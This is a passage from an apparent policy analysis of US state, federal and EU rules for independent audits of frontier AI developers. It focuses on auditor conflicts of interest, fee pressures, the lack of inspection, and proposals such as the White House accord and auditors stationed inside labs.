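New York's bias auditors disagreed about whether an auditor could advise its client. California's second rule settles the question by letting an auditor recommend a remedy for each problem it finds, but not build the remedy and then audit it. The employment rule is weaker than it first looks, because an auditor can accept a job with a client the day after finishing the audit. An earlier draft would have required a 12-month wait, as the American rules on listed companies do.

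AB 1405 also protects whistleblowers inside audit firms. A firm may not stop an employee from reporting its violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish one who does. This could do more to prevent inadequate audits than any of the conflict-of-interest rules, because a junior auditor whose manager tells her to sign for a test nobody ran knows about it long before a client or regulator could. Most of the American auditors who answered the Cohen Commission's survey in 1976 admitted to signing for steps they had skipped. Illinois protects certain employees of developers when they report dangers, but its Act has no similar rule for auditors' staff.

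Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove an auditor that has broken the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to contest the removal or "cure" the violation. An auditor can cure an out-of-date registration, but not a failure to run the necessary tests before signing last year's report. The agency has no duty to inspect auditors' files on its own initiative. New York City's regulator also waited for complaints, and it missed most of the possible breaches that the state's auditors later found.

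Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's rules, including the AICPA's code of conduct. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This doesn't obviously create a loophole, since the profession's rules are longer and older than the new ones. But those rules and the profession's peer reviews did not prevent the complaints about near-identical SOC 2 reports.

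### Optional verification and the objection that it is too early

SB 813 requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after misrepresentations in an audit report, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

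Of the three laws, SB 813 comes closest to regulating fees. It lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency could use this wording to object to a first bid far below cost, but it would not help if prices fell across the whole market. Suppose a careful assessment costs $800,000, but most companies buy superficial ones for $200,000. The market rate would then be close to $200,000, and the careful assessor's fee would look unreasonable.

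A certificate's legal effect also influences what buyers want from it. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage, and a later draft would have made courts presume that those developers had taken reasonable care. A developer could have gained the same protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive, so a court can ask how good it was. This gives a developer that expects to be sued some reason to pay for a better audit.

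The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a website that reports on public meetings. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that would have to deal with these auditors, but the UK government, which is trying to promote the industry, has made the same complaint about standards.

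Bennett was speaking about an earlier draft, and the final laws partly address her criticism. The registry now opens in 2029 instead of 2027, a year after the criteria for verification organisations are due. But those criteria will not apply to ordinary registered auditors, who only have to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none are available by 2029, the state will register auditors without a common measure of their work. Supporters might reply that a list of auditors and a way to report them would still be useful, since the state currently has neither.

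High registration fees could also drive out small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If the agency recovered $5 million from 50 auditors in equal shares, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a specialist with ten employees might leave the market. The final law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme and lets the agency charge less.

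### How the laws compare with the rules for financial auditors

Both states borrowed from the rules that the US and the EU apply to financial auditors, but they borrowed unevenly:

| Safeguard in financial audit | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors or shareholders appoint the auditor | Absent: the developer chooses | Absent: the company chooses |
| The client pays, but never according to the result | Adopted | Partly adopted: explicit only for verification organisations |
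| Ban on most consulting for audit clients | Partly adopted: neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Partly adopted: auditors may not audit their own work |
| Publication of fees | Absent | Partly adopted: verification organisations report relevant changes in funding, but not fees |
| Limit on dependence on one client | Absent | Absent |
| Rotation of partners or firms | Absent | Absent |
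| Routine inspection by an outside body | Absent | Partly adopted: investigation of complaints only |
| Liability of the auditor | Absent | Partly adopted: removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

People harmed by a careless audit may still be able to sue the auditor under ordinary law, but none of the three laws makes this easier.

The most serious gap is the lack of inspection, which has better evidence behind it than most of the other safeguards. Suppose two qualified auditors offer to do an Illinois audit, one for $2 million and the other for $600,000. The cheaper one may have better software or plan to read a third as much. The developer can satisfy the Act with either, and no official has to find out which explanation is right. Illinois officials may not see the full report, because the Act gives them access, on request, only to a version with the permitted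 redactions.

Some of the other omissions are easier to defend. Studies of Italy and Spain gave little reason to think that compulsory rotation of audit firms is worth the cost, and it would be hard to manage when only a few organisations can do the work. A strict limit on dependence might disqualify them all.

### Seven developers and the 15% threshold

An AI auditor that charges every client the same fee and has no other income needs at least seven clients to stay under the EU's 15% threshold for dependence on one client.

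Now suppose that the Illinois law covers only seven developers. The number is illustrative, but few companies train models of this size and also earn over $500 million a year. With one auditor for each developer, the market divides like this:

| Auditors in the market | Clients of each | Largest share of an auditor's income from one client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 33.3% |
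| 3 | 3, 2 and 2 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 each | 100% |

Only a single auditor that served all seven developers would get less than 15% of its income from each, and only if their fees were equal. If one developer needed twice as much testing and paid twice as much, it would provide 25% of the auditor's income.

If a rule written to protect independence left only one auditor, that auditor would have little to fear from a developer that threatened to leave, because the developer would have no other auditor to hire. The monopoly could also charge almost any fee, and nobody else would be doing similar work to compare its reports with. If it closed or lost its best staff, all seven developers would be without an auditor at once.

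Auditors can escape this problem by earning money from other work or raising donations. If two developers pay an auditor $1 million each, its total income has to reach about $6.7 million, so it needs another $4.7 million from bias audits, security certificates or other sources. A non-profit that received $20 million from donors and charged three developers $1 million each would get only 4.3% of its income from each. It would still depend on the developers for access to their models, which the percentage does not measure.

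Large diversified firms pass the test most easily. For a firm with revenue of $20 billion, a $5 million audit fee is 0.025% of the total. But such a firm may also sell the developer consulting worth several times that fee. EY, for example, already advises boards on AI oversight, and a partner in risk consulting co-wrote its guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to other companies.

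Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest". It may cover only shares and loans, or it may also cover consulting contracts and reseller agreements. A cap on consulting fees, like the EU's limit of 70% of average audit fees, would suit this market better than a 15% threshold on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client, because the cap works even when there are few developers.

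### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It has four commitments and focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the title suggests, the accord is not legally binding.

Desai, the Schellman chief executive, welcomes the accord but criticises it for not defining independence. It doesn't specify who may do the assessments or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its safeguards, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors,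 disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of assessors' quality.

Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would exclude some of its cheaper rivals. Another auditor openly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Both have an interest in higher fees, but it is a matter of record that the accord does not address independence. Desai also accepts that audits can cost too much, and writes that part of the market would go unexamined if smaller developers could not afford them.

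The companies agreed to dates in early December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have a committee of independent directors meet to review compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group that negotiated these dates. He earlier chaired the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB.

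The auditors will thus start work before the standards exist, and they have no set date to finish. The short deadline for hiring an auditor could raise or lower fees. Six large companies looking for one in the same four weeks could push fees up, since few people can do the work. But a company that only wants to meet the deadline can sign with whoever is available and agree on a small job.

### Europe's terms for external evaluators

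The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to test the model themselves and also have outsiders evaluate it. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

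The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it could reward developers for offering low fees. If a proper evaluation costs €500,000 and the developer advertises €100,000, qualified evaluators may not apply, and the developer can report that it found none. The European AI Office could prevent this by asking how much the developer offered.

The code is stronger on access after release. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including the model's chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure policy, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contract with METR for GPT-5.6 Sol gave the company more control over what METR could publish than these terms do. Illinois gives access only to the auditor the developer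 hires, while the European terms could let several evaluators examine the same model and disagree in public.

### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB, which would fill the largest gap in the American laws. California considered a similar body in a draft of SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The final law gives a smaller task to an existing agency and does not require it to reopen completed audits.

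With seven developers, an inspector of AI auditors could examine every audit every year, rather than a sample as inspectors of accountants do. No auditor could then count on its work going unchecked.

The funding would also have to work differently. The PCAOB's levy on companies is only about 1.5% of what they pay their auditors. If seven AI audits cost $2 million each, a 1.5% levy would raise $210,000, enough for perhaps one inspector. If the body instead spent $1.4 million, a tenth of the audit fees, on repeating parts of the audits, each developer's share would be $200,000, or 0.04% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law could cover.

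Illinois already has a way to collect this money, because the Act lets the emergency management agency charge developers for the cost of administering the law. Legislators would have to add inspection to the agency's duties, give inspectors access to the auditor's working papers, and limit the developer's power to stop the auditor from keeping those papers.

Staff would be harder to find than money, because the inspectors would come from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors and the developers' own safety teams. Many would have worked with the people they were inspecting. An AI inspectorate would also need protection from the kind of political intervention that has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board.

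### Bills in Congress and Sacramento

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives an overview of American proposals for outside assessment made by legislators, officials and companies by September 2026. One of the main federal bills is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. It would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The "I" and "E" in its name stand for "Independent Evaluation" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

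Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Such records matter because an auditor who arrives in December can rerun a test from March if the developer has kept that version of the model, but cannot reconstruct a March meeting at which someone objected to the release unless somebody wrote the objection down. Software can keep these records cheaply, which would let auditors spend more of a limited fee on judging them.

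Sponsors have since revised the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the bill would now create a regulator in the Commerce Department but set no binding federal safety standards, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. Federal audits could still replace the Illinois ones, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. The state can designate only rules that require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify because it defines neither the auditor nor the audit.

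California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced another bill on 7 December 2026. Her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the auditors as stationed inside the companies.

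Auditors stationed inside a developer would have the kind of access that Apollo Research wants, and would be harder to replace with a quick automated test. If each of seven developers needed four full-time auditors at $400,000 a year, each developer would pay $1.6 million a year, and the seven together would need 28 specialists. A developer that wanted to pay less could press for two auditors instead of four, but outsiders could at least count them. The risk of cultural capture, which critics saw in Anthropic's similar offer, would be greater if the developer could also decide whether to renew the auditors' contract.
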